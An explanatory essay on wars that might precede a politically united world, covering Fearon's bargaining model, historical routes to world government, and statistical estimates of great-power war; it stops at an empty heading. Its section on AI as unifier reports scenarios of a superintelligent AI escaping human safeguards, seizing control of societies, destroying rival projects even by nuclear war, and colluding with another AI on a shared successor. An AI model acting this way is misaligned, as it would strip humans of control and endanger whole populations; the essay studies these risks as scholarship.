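# Armed conflict on the way to a politically united world with advanced AI: drivers, scenarios and estimates

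## What the question means and the ideas it rests on

Armed conflict on the way to a politically united world means the wars that states or other groups might fight before humanity comes under a single political authority, if it ever does. The topic spans international relations, the philosophy of the long-term future and the study of advanced AI. The hope that such an authority would end war goes back at least to the early fourteenth century, when Dante argued for one monarch over the whole earth because a ruler who already possesses everything has nothing left to covet and can hold lesser kings inside their borders (*World Government*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). AI came into the discussion much later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think that whoever first builds AI far beyond human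 ability could take over the world, and warns that this prospect alone could set off an arms race.

People who work on the topic use very different methods. Forecasters estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date. The platform Metaculus, for example, combines many people's forecasts into one estimate that is updated over time. Philosophers of the long-term future ask which events could set the course of civilisation for centuries or permanently. AI scenario writers describe, often year by year, how the technology might develop and how governments might respond. International relations scholars have theories of why states fight and a long record of wars to test them on. Defence institutes such as the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, publish assessments and run war games. The results are hard to combine because the base rate from past wars includes no case of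 superintelligent AI, and scenarios that do include it have no historical record to support them.

### What would count as political unity

World government, in the encyclopedia's broad sense, means all humankind under one common political authority. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Wendt (2003) defines a world state more strictly, as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. People commonly define ordinary states the same way. Inside France, only the French state and those who act on its authority may rightfully use armed force, and in a world state the same would hold for the planet. Such a state could be a democracy or an empire. In the version called a world federation, member states keep their local powers and hand certain matters, above all armed force, to a common government.

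Looser arrangements fall short of this, whatever they are called. In 1795, Kant distinguished an "international state", which would grow until it included all the peoples of the earth, from a "pacific federation", whose members keep their sovereignty and secure one another's freedom. Only the international state would be a world federation in the modern sense. The United Nations is closer to Kant's pacific federation, since its members keep their own armies. The plan the Abbé de Saint-Pierre published in 1713 went further, though only for Europe. Princes would transfer their right to make war to a permanent congress, and all would join in attacking any prince who defied it.

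In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it.

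A singleton can therefore exist without a world government. In Bostrom's description, a superintelligent machine might keep the peace in the background, almost undetectable in daily life, while countries kept their parliaments and borders. Conversely, he would not count a government of the whole earth as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. By the same reasoning, a young world federation with legal authority over its members but no means of disarming a rebellious one would be a world state in law but not a singleton. The distinction matters for war because a single agency could gain control of the world in ways other than conquering territory.

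Scholars dispute whether the world will unite politically. Wendt calls a world state inevitable. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he says the question is open.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) require performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Rendall and colleagues require AI to be at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, which is harder to reach. Forecasts of AGI can differ by years because of the definition alone.

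Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be slow, giving states time to adapt. It could also be very fast, through an intelligence explosion in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same work faster and better, and so on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and ordinary practice, which all take time.

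A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. The second condition is harder to meet. A state whose weapons are better for two years has a decisive advantage only if it can use that time to stop others from catching up. Bostrom describes gaining such an advantage as one plausible way to form a singleton. AGI might not give anyone such a lead, since several states could reach it at about the same time or steal it from one another.

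Superintelligence remains hypothetical. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few believing it has already arrived.

### What counts as war

Researchers who compile lists of wars usually require at least 1,000 battle deaths. This threshold excludes border skirmishes and much of what might happen between rivals in AI. A missile strike on a data centre that killed fifty people would not count as a war, though it could start one. The First World War killed almost ten million people and the Second more than fifty million, so conflicts that count as wars can differ in size by a factor of 50,000. The main concern here is great-power war, meaning war between two or more of the strongest states,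 such as the United States, China and Russia.

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack. For example, a government acts preventively if it bombs a half-built weapons plant because it fears the balance of power ten years from now, and pre-emptively if it bombs an airfield because it believes enemy planes will take off tonight. In both cases the attacker may sincerely call the act self-defence.

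### Fearon's puzzle

Much later work on war builds on a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon posed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement ends it. Fearon asks what prevents them from doing so. War can't be explained just by each side expecting to gain more than it lost, because an agreement could have delivered the gains without the losses. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, means that nothing stops a state from using force, but it doesn't explain why a state would choose to fight when it could settle the dispute less destructively.

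He put the puzzle into a small model. States A and B dispute something divisible, such as a territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A *a* and B *b*, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*. B prefers peace if its own share is larger than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the sum of the two sides' costs.

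Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. If A holds only 0.4 today, it would rather fight than keep that share, so its threats are serious. But B can remove the danger by conceding slightly more than 0.1, which would leave it with just under 0.5, compared with 0.3 from war.

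Superior strength shifts the range without closing it. If A's chance of victory were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so B would have to accept a worse settlement but would still prefer it to war. Higher stakes narrow the range because Fearon measures each side's costs relative to what it stands to win. With A's chance of victory at 0.6, if the prize became ten times as valuable and the destruction stayed the same, each side's cost would fall to 0.01 and the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61. People fighting for lasting control of the world might see the stakes this way, although a nuclear war would also raise the costs.

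The result requires that there be some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it, that the stakes be divisible, and that leaders not enjoy gambling with their countries. Fearon thinks this last condition holds for nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. Leaders who dislike risk will concede more to avoid a war, which widens the range. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. It therefore leaves out leaders whose biases keep them from seeing the losses a war would bring, and leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon sets the last case aside for the sake of the theory, but believes it is very important in practice.

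### Why bargaining fails

If rational states fight anyway, something must keep them from finding or keeping a deal inside the range. Fearon gives three possible reasons:

- Private information with a motive to bluff: leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they can gain by exaggerating or hiding them.
- Commitment problems: a deal that both sides would like fails because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.
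- Indivisible stakes: the dispute allows only a few outcomes, and none of them falls inside the range.

Fearon illustrates private information with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to more than 1, and such optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. In the example with *p* = 0.6, if B comes to believe that its own chance of winning is 0.7, it will insist on more than 0.6 of the prize while A insists on more than 0.5, and no division can satisfy both. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but it could not persuade Russia that it was overconfident. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing how Japan planned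 to win would have made winning harder.

Commitment problems can arise even when both sides know everything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to hold back. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large military advantage. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.45 chance if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will hold back only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55. No division meets both conditions, though both states would still prefer many divisions to a war they began at the same moment.

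Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when many in Europe exaggerated the value of attacking first, he does not find leaders reasoning that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes. He also treats preventive war as a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is the stronger side.

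Fearon himself considers indivisible stakes the weakest of the three explanations. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be divided. But states can compensate each other, link one dispute to another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), a political scientist who extended this work, went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. A lottery does require the loser to accept the result, so the problem is again one of commitment. Unenforceable promises are also central to much of the reasoning about AI and war.

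### Two questions about war and unity

States have no authority above them to keep the peace, and a world authority would fill that role. This is a good reason to expect fewer wars between states once such an authority exists and works, but it gives no reason to expect a peaceful transition. Discussions of the transition often confuse whether war is likely before unity with whether unity requires war.

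The likelihood of war before unity depends on the risk of war each year and on how long unity takes. Even a small annual risk adds up over time: if the chance of a great-power war were, for illustration, 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 percent. Such a war might have nothing to do with unification. For example, two powers could fight over an island in 2040 and join a federation by treaty generations later.

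Whether unity requires war is a question about causes, so a high probability of war doesn't answer it. Rousseau thought the princes of Europe would never agree to a federation voluntarily: "No Federation could ever be established except by a revolution." He added that the upheaval might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. If he was right, working for unity is itself dangerous, but if unity doesn't require war and war is merely likely in the meantime, a quicker peaceful union would mean fewer years at risk.

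"Needing war" can also mean more than one thing. A conqueror might use war to impose unity, or a terrible war might persuade the survivors to accept it. Kant gave war the second role. He thought the hard experience of it would drive states into a federation that reason could have recommended without it. Bostrom considers both possibilities. An attempt to create a singleton by force could cause serious losses where its opponents have significant power, and so could an attempt to prevent one. He also thinks support for a singleton might grow gradually if people come to see that separate states cannot solve problems such as arms races. In his view, a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. He observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But neither ever held a monopoly of force, so they are evidence that great wars push states to cooperate,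 and only weak evidence that a world state would have to begin with such a war.

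## How a world state might form, and the wars expected on each route

No world state has existed, so writers who ask how one might form usually argue from how smaller states formed. Carneiro's *The Circumscription Theory* sorts explanations of how those states formed into voluntaristic theories, in which villages gave up their independence peacefully because they gained by it, and coercive theories, in which stronger groups forced them to. Proposals for a world state divide similarly, though many mix persuasion with force. In 1946, for instance, Bertrand Russell hoped that the Soviet Union would agree to join a world confederation, but he was willing to risk war to get that agreement.

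### Conquest and the falling number of states

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, Carneiro defends his theory that states form through coercion, which he based on a contrast between Amazonia and the coast of Peru. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move away and clear new forest about as good as the old. On the coast of Peru, villages farmed narrow river valleys with desert on either side. Once a valley had filled up, the losers of a war had nowhere to go, so they stayed and submitted. Villages merged into chiefdoms, stronger chiefdoms conquered weaker ones, and small states emerged. Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, compared with 193 when he spoke. He called the trend towards a world state irresistible and said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily.

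If he is right, the whole earth now resembles one of those valleys, since a defeated state has no empty land to retreat to. The political scientist Rein Taagepera observes in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) that much of the area of past record-breaking empires was thinly populated desert, steppe or tundra. States have now divided up nearly all such land, so an empire could set a new record only by gaining territory from other states, through conquest or merger.

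Some communities have given up sovereignty willingly, however. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012), a reply to Carneiro, accepts that government over several communities most often begins with conquest or the threat of it, but adds that independent communities sometimes unite because a powerful neighbour threatens to subjugate them. This exception is hard to apply to the whole planet, because the last union would have no neighbour left to fear. Something else would have to frighten its members into joining.

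Several scholars have extended the long trend into the future to estimate when only one polity will remain. Taagepera uses an "effective number" of polities, which gives more weight to larger ones, because a simple count would treat Nauru and Russia as equals. He took each polity's area from historical atlases, squared its share of the world's dry land, added up the squares and divided 1 by the total. A world split equally between two states has an effective number of 2. If one state holds half the land and fifty others hold 1 percent each, the effective number is only about 4, although there are 51 states. Small polities hardly affect the result, so it matters little that ancient maps rarely show them.

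By this measure, the world may have had as many as a million polities before the first Egyptian states appeared around 3000 BC. It had 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and 24 in 1995. The best-fitting curve is *N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*), where *t* is the year AD, so the effective number halves about every 365 years. It reaches 1 around the year 3800, when Taagepera would put the chance of a single world polity at 50 percent. Using populations instead of areas moves the date to about the year 4300, and requiring both curves to reach 1 in the same year gives about 4000. He also reports three earlier projections by other scholars, two of which give much earlier dates for unity.

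| Projection | What it extends into the future | Date of a single polity |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Sizes of past empires, assuming that some state will always be at least as large as the Soviet Union | 50 percent chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978) | The number of independent political units | About 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | The area of the largest empire, growing exponentially | About 3500 |
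| Taagepera, by area | The effective number of polities | About 3800 |
| Taagepera, by population | The effective number of polities | About 4300 |

The dates are two thousand years apart because the authors measured different things and assumed different rates of change. Naroll's assumption failed within a generation, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and no state since has been as large. Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the number of political units to fall much faster than it has so far. At a constant rate, the fall from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005 would not reach 1 until about 4350. Carneiro seems to have become less sure of the early date, because he said in an interview published with the 2005 lecture that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

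None of these dates deserves much confidence. The population curve is especially weak. Taagepera himself says the effective number has hardly fallen since about AD 100, and his equation gives a value of about 6 for 1995, when the actual value was 15. The area curve fits better, but actual values have differed from it by up to a factor of ten. If they differed that much toward unity, a world state could appear briefly around 2600. He thinks an earlier one is highly unlikely.

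He also found three sudden jumps in the size of polities, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and links each to new ways of organising or communicating. Another such jump would make any projection from the average rate useless. Cesare Marchetti and Jesse Ausubel, who also study empires quantitatively, thought air travel had made one possible. They argued that empires have tended to extend about two weeks' travel from the capital. The whole world is now within that limit by air, so they thought a global empire might be only a few generations away.

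The curves also don't show how much fighting to expect, because the number of polities falls by one whether a state conquers its neighbour or the two merge by treaty. Writers who expect conquest tend to expect it on an enormous scale. Max Ostrovsky, a scholar of international relations, foresees a third world war between a North American and a Eurasian bloc, after which the victor, if civilisation survives, annexes the rest of the world. But today's strongest states have a nuclear second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate after absorbing a first strike. A would-be conqueror would have to disarm them first or accept the loss of its own cities.

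Even a state that conquered the world might not hold it for long. The median large polity has kept more than half its peak area for only 130 years, and Taagepera found no change in that figure over five millennia. Polities that grew faster tended to shrink sooner. According to Carneiro, conquests break up because the conqueror usually leaves the defeated chiefs in office for convenience, and they look for a chance to break away. Around 1560, Spanish visitors to Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, joined an expedition to punish a subject chiefdom that had stopped paying tribute. In Virginia, the ruler Powhatan avoided this problem by replacing the chiefs with his own brothers and sons, but a world empire would need a great many people it could trust to govern.

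A dominant power might settle for controlling other states without annexing them. Rome bound many of its neighbours by treaties that left them formally sovereign but dependent on its protection. Such hegemony takes less force to maintain than annexation, but it falls short of a world state as long as the dependent states keep their own armies and could change sides.

### Consent under threat

Even without an outside enemy, fear of war might push the whole world to unite. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914 before the First World War began, a war with "atomic bombs" destroys most of the great cities in the 1950s. The surviving rulers meet at Brissago, in the Swiss Alps, to give up their powers to a world republic. One Balkan king pretends to join, hides some bombs and tries to destroy the new government from the air, so the government has to hunt him down. In *The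 Shape of Things to Come* (1933), Wells was less hopeful that the world would unite by consent. A long war and a plague ruin the old states, and an organisation of airmen that controls the surviving transport imposes a world government and rules as a dictatorship for decades.

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, turned the idea into a general theory in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). He argued that wars break out wherever sovereign units of equal standing come into contact, and stop when those units come under a shared law. In his account, towns and feudal lords fought one another until kings subdued them, and nations now fight because they have no shared law above them. He thought a league of sovereign states would not solve this, because each member would remain free to break its promises. This is close to what Fearon later called a commitment problem. Reves's argument explains why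 a world government might keep the peace, but it is weaker at explaining how one could form. Kings usually subdued the lords by force, and Reves was prepared to accept unification by conquest if states would not agree to unite.

After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein made a more specific proposal in an interview published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945. He urged the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government, to which the United States would entrust the secret of the bomb. He wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution, hoping this would ease its suspicions. The government would control all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. Einstein admitted that he feared its tyranny but feared another war more. He thought that if states did not create a world government by agreement, one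 would come anyway when the winner of a future war dominated everybody else.

Two years later, with the Soviet Union opposed, he suggested in the same magazine that the willing countries begin without it. Their partial world government should cover at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial areas, stay open to non-members and avoid acting as an alliance against them. That last condition would have been very hard to meet, because the union's combined armed forces would have given Soviet leaders good reason for alarm whatever the members intended.

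Russell went further in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946). He argued that a war with atomic weapons on both sides would be ruinous, that only an international authority with a monopoly on such weapons could prevent one, and that the American monopoly gave a brief chance to create that authority. He therefore proposed that the United States and Britain form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, he wanted them to press it even at the risk of war, but he expected Soviet leaders to give way.

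Russell's essay proposes a threat that he hoped would make war unnecessary, though people have often described it as a call for preventive war. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it and has a better option than fighting. The Soviet Union would have had to give up the chance to build its own bomb and trust an authority that its rivals had founded and would probably dominate, with no guarantee that the terms would not get worse once it had disarmed. The threat was also weaker than it looked, because the American arsenal was still small and the Soviet army was large and close to western Europe.

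No government tried Russell's plan, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. The closest official attempt was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

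This history is some evidence against the expectation that a state with a temporary lead will use it to unite the world by force. The United States had such a lead for four years and mostly worked through alliances, aid and diplomacy. But this is only one case, and that government was tired of war and its advantage was far from decisive. A government that believed its lead could become permanent might choose differently.

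### What the world wars produced

Other writers expect a catastrophe before states consent to unite. In *A Short History of the Future* (1989), the historian W. Warren Wagar describes the next two centuries as if from the year 2200. Giant corporations dominate the early decades, and in 2044 a nuclear war kills most of the world's people. A movement called the World Party, which had prepared for such a collapse, then wins over or subdues the surviving states and founds a socialist world commonwealth. In the following century its citizens vote to dissolve it into thousands of self-governing communities. Wagar sympathised with world government, but even in his account the catastrophe doesn't persuade everyone, and union takes further fighting.

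The two world wars are the best available test of the claim that catastrophe produces union, because after each one leaders tried to build an institution that would prevent another. In 1919 they drew up the Covenant of the League of Nations. The League had no army, most of its important decisions required unanimity, and the United States never joined, although its president had championed the League. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933. In 1945 the victors gave the United Nations stronger formal powers, including a Security Council that could order military action. But each of the five permanent members could veto such action, and states never concluded the agreements that were meant to put forces permanently at the Council's disposal.

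The timing also weakens the case that fear of the bomb was the cause. Delegates signed the UN Charter in June 1945, six weeks before Hiroshima. States had therefore settled on an organisation that left them sovereign before the bomb was used, and they did not reopen the question afterwards, although Einstein and Russell expected the bomb to drive states together.

The number of polities doesn't support the claim either. The British Empire did reach its greatest extent a few years after the First World War, partly by taking over German and Ottoman territory. But after the Second World War the European empires broke up, and Taagepera's effective number of polities by area rose from its low of 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990, even before the Soviet Union ended. Exhausted states found it harder to hold the territory they already ruled. Earlier collapses followed the same pattern, and the effective number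 sometimes jumped back to nearly 1,000 between the great ancient and medieval empires.

Defenders of the claim can answer that the wars were not terrible enough. The strongest victors of 1945 still had working governments and large armies, and they soon divided into two camps. In the stories by Wells and Wagar, the catastrophe wrecks all the great powers at once, so nobody has both the motive and the strength to refuse a world government. But a war that destroyed every major army might also destroy the transport, communications and administration that such a government would need. Wells solves this by giving the airmen the only working transport, and Wagar by having a party ready in advance. Without something similar, the war would be more likely to leave many weak local governments.

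### Wendt's argument from the struggle for recognition

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt argues that a world state will form even if no government sets out to create one. He points to two pressures. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals with a right to exist, and they fight when denied that recognition. Technology also makes war increasingly destructive, so an arrangement that lets force settle these conflicts becomes harder to tolerate. He considers every arrangement short of a world state unstable because it leaves some demand for recognition unmet.

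Wendt describes five stages. In the first, a system of states, no state recognises another's right to exist, and conquest is an ordinary part of politics. In the second, a society of states, members recognise each other's sovereignty but may still fight limited wars. In the third, world society, states settle their disputes without violence but have no duty to protect one another from an aggressor. The fourth, collective security, adds that duty, but any member can still withdraw its cooperation and its army. In the fifth, a world state, members permanently give up the right to decide alone on the use of force. Wendt doesn't think this requires a single world army or a single leader, as long as binding procedures govern all organised violence.

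This route begins without any decision to unify. Wendt gives war an important part in it, though in theory a mostly peaceful drift could complete it. Weaker states and peoples can resist when the strong refuse to treat them as equals. As destructive weapons spread, they can do more damage, which he expects to make them harder for the great powers to ignore. The great powers have the most to lose from a world state and could fight for a long time to keep their privileges. In Wendt's view, one state could also create a world state sooner by conquering the others, provided that it then recognises the conquered as full subjects. If it merely subdued them, their struggle for recognition would continue and the empire would eventually break up.

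Vaughn Shannon, a political scientist, objected in 2005 that the word "inevitable" contradicts Wendt's earlier work, which had argued that the effects of anarchy depend on how states choose to treat one another. If leaders can learn to live as friends without a common government, they can choose not to form a world state. Wendt replied that people's choices affect how fast the process moves and which path it takes, but not where it ends. This makes his claim very difficult to test, because a century of peace among sovereign states could be counted as a pause and the collapse of a new world state as a setback.

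The wish for recognition also often breaks states up, which is a problem for Wendt's theory. Colonies fought for independence in the twentieth century largely because their people wanted to be recognised as nations, which to them meant having their own state and army. Wendt can reply that these new states had to exist before they could join a union as equals, which may well be true. If so, the same motive can increase the number of states for a long time before reducing it, and his theory gives little guidance about when the number will start to fall. He guessed that a world state would take one or two centuries to form.

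### Gradual integration

On the remaining non-AI route, governments hand over one function at a time because they can't manage some problem alone. The journalist Strobe Talbott was so confident in this route that he bet, in Time's *The Birth of the Global Nation* (1992), that all states would recognise a single global authority within a hundred years. World-systems scholars, who study long-run patterns among cities and states, have also expected the trend to end in one world state, though *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005) says only that this will "probably eventually" happen.

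The historian Michael Bess describes a slower version in *Planet in Peril* (2022). He argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI all require planet-wide action, and that existing institutions can't deliver it. He proposes reforming the United Nations in small steps over the coming century or more until it can coordinate such action. The main obstacles are ideological polarisation inside countries and political fragmentation between them, including the divide between democracies and dictatorships. To sceptics who call this utopian, he replies that governments can begin with modest forms of cooperation that are useful in themselves, rather than taking one great leap, and that each success would make the next step easier to imagine.

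The European Union is the best evidence both for and against this answer. In 1951, six years after the Second World War, France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and war between them is now almost unthinkable. But when the same six countries signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, the French parliament rejected it two years later. Seventy years on, the EU's members share a market, a court and a parliament but still command their own forces. When Britain left in 2020, nobody considered using force to keep it in. European integration has gone furthest in trade and law, and has mostly stopped short of the monopoly of force that defines a world state.

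Europe also had an outside protector and an outside enemy, which a gradual union of the whole world would lack. American protection made it safer for France to accept a stronger West Germany, and fear of the Soviet Union gave all six members a reason to stay together. A gradual world union could stall when the great powers had to place their nuclear weapons under common control, and a crisis could then undo decades of cooperation.

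Forming a world state by consent would take the least force of any route, but war could still follow. Thirteen American states united by consent in the 1780s, and the country fought a civil war over secession in the 1860s. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, warned that the prospect of a world government would invite states to prepare for a world civil war.

### AI as the unifier

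Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, that a singleton will eventually form, doesn't depend on AI. He supports it partly with the trend the anthropologists describe, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and partly with the expectation that better surveillance and communication would help a single agency keep control. Advanced AI could bring unity much faster than these trends suggest. It might give one group a decisive strategic advantage, and it might also solve the problem of disloyal governors. An empire whose officials, soldiers and police were machines that reliably obeyed would not depend on the cooperation of conquered chiefs, so the 130-year median would be a poor guide to how long it could last.

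In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) uses "singleton" mainly for a superintelligent AI that takes over decision-making for whole societies. The paradox is that such an AI might end war among humans for good, but the attempt to build it might also cause a catastrophic war between those who already have one and those who are still trying.

The route starts with an arms race. A government may join without wanting a singleton, because it fears that a rival will get one. Zweibelson compares this with the nuclear and space races, but notes that people kept control of the weapons in those races and could deter each other. The winner of this race may hand control to the machine, deliberately or not, and Zweibelson doubts that any safeguard designed by a lesser intelligence could contain it for long.

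Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China all nearing superintelligence at the same time. The first superintelligent machine might persuade the other countries to abandon their projects by offering to protect the whole world in return. It might also regard the rival projects as a threat and destroy them, even if that meant nuclear war. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked partly because the people on both sides share a human outlook, and he sees no assurance that a machine would reason the same way. If two countries reached superintelligence at almost the same time and their machines had incompatible aims, he expects total war with a single winner and probably no human in charge on either side.

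Neither of these two machines would yet be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since each could still threaten the other's supremacy. The danger lies in the period before a singleton exists, and the length of that period matters a great deal. A long, even race would give rivals time to bargain but also time to arm. A sudden, large lead might leave nobody able to resist, so conquest could involve little fighting. The most dangerous situation is probably one in which a rival sees that it is about to lose and can still strike.

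Zweibelson's peaceful outcome also depends on trust. A country that gives up its project in exchange for protection can't enforce the bargain afterwards, because it will be facing the most powerful agent that has ever existed. Humans might therefore prefer to fight even if offered a fair settlement. Two AI systems might do better, for example by jointly designing a successor that serves both their aims, as they do in one ending of the scenario AI 2027. But the people in either country might not gain from such an agreement.

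His article describes possibilities without estimating how likely they are. He also assumes that a superintelligent machine, once it existed, could take control of armed forces, factories and populations, which is the step that sceptics of a rapid takeover doubt most. In 2023 he thought such machines were decades, if not centuries, away. If the shorter forecasts that have since become common are right, states would face this race with the weapons, alliances and suspicions they have now, because none of the slower routes would have had time to change them.

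## Estimating the chance of a great-power war

Researchers estimate the yearly risk of a great-power war by counting past wars or by asking people for their judgement, and most published figures mix the two.

### The timing and size of past wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson looked for statistical patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945 and came to two conclusions, which *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates in modern terms. The first is that new wars begin at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), so a long quiet spell makes the next war neither more nor less likely. The second is that the sizes of wars follow a power law, under which the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). The constant α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

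Quantities that follow a power law vary far more than familiar ones such as height. Clauset imagines a United States in which heights keep their present average but follow a power law. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring these Americans one at a time would record many tiny people, then one so tall that the average so far would jump.

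Battle deaths are concentrated in a few very large wars. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers 95 wars between states since the early nineteenth century. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the mean was 334,000. The Second World War accounts for more than half of the battle deaths in all 95.

### Clauset's test of the long peace

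Large wars have been rare since 1945, a period many scholars call the long peace. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether Richardson's unchanging process could have produced it by chance. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths from 1823 to 2003, one starting every 1.91 years on average. The gaps between wars were consistent with wars starting at a constant rate. A power law with α of about 1.53 fitted the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths, but not the smaller ones.

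These numbers allow a rough estimate of the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. At one war every 1.91 years, there would be about 52 wars in a century. In the past, 54 percent of wars caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. With α at 1.53, the share of those wars that cause at least *k* times that many deaths is *k*^(−0.53). The Second World War caused about 2,356 times as many, so the share that reach its size is 1.63 percent. Multiplying 52 by 0.54 and by 0.0163 gives an average of 0.46 such wars per century, or a 37 percent chance of at least one. Clauset, who averages over many slightly different fits, gets 43 percent.

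The result is very sensitive to α. Clauset's estimate of α has a margin of error of ±0.07, and repeating the rough calculation at the two ends of that range gives 23 percent and 55 percent.

To test whether the long peace could be due to chance, Clauset counted as "large" any war in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Between 1823 and 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories that kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list, so any peaceful stretch arose by chance. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11 percent contained a period comparably violent to 1914 to 1939.

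Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last to count as a statistical change. He extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that large wars would continue at the slower post-war rate. The pattern took about another hundred years to become statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would reach that level only a few decades sooner.

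This result reflects the weakness of the test as much as the state of the world. There are so few large wars to count that their rate could have halved in 1945 without anyone being able to prove it yet. Clauset accepts that the process may have changed, and claims only that the change cannot have been dramatic. He also treats the whole world as one system, so more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia could hide a real peace among the strongest states. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* gets more cases by including disputes in which a state only threatened or displayed force, but it is unclear how much researchers can learn about world wars from such disputes.

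### Pinker and his critics

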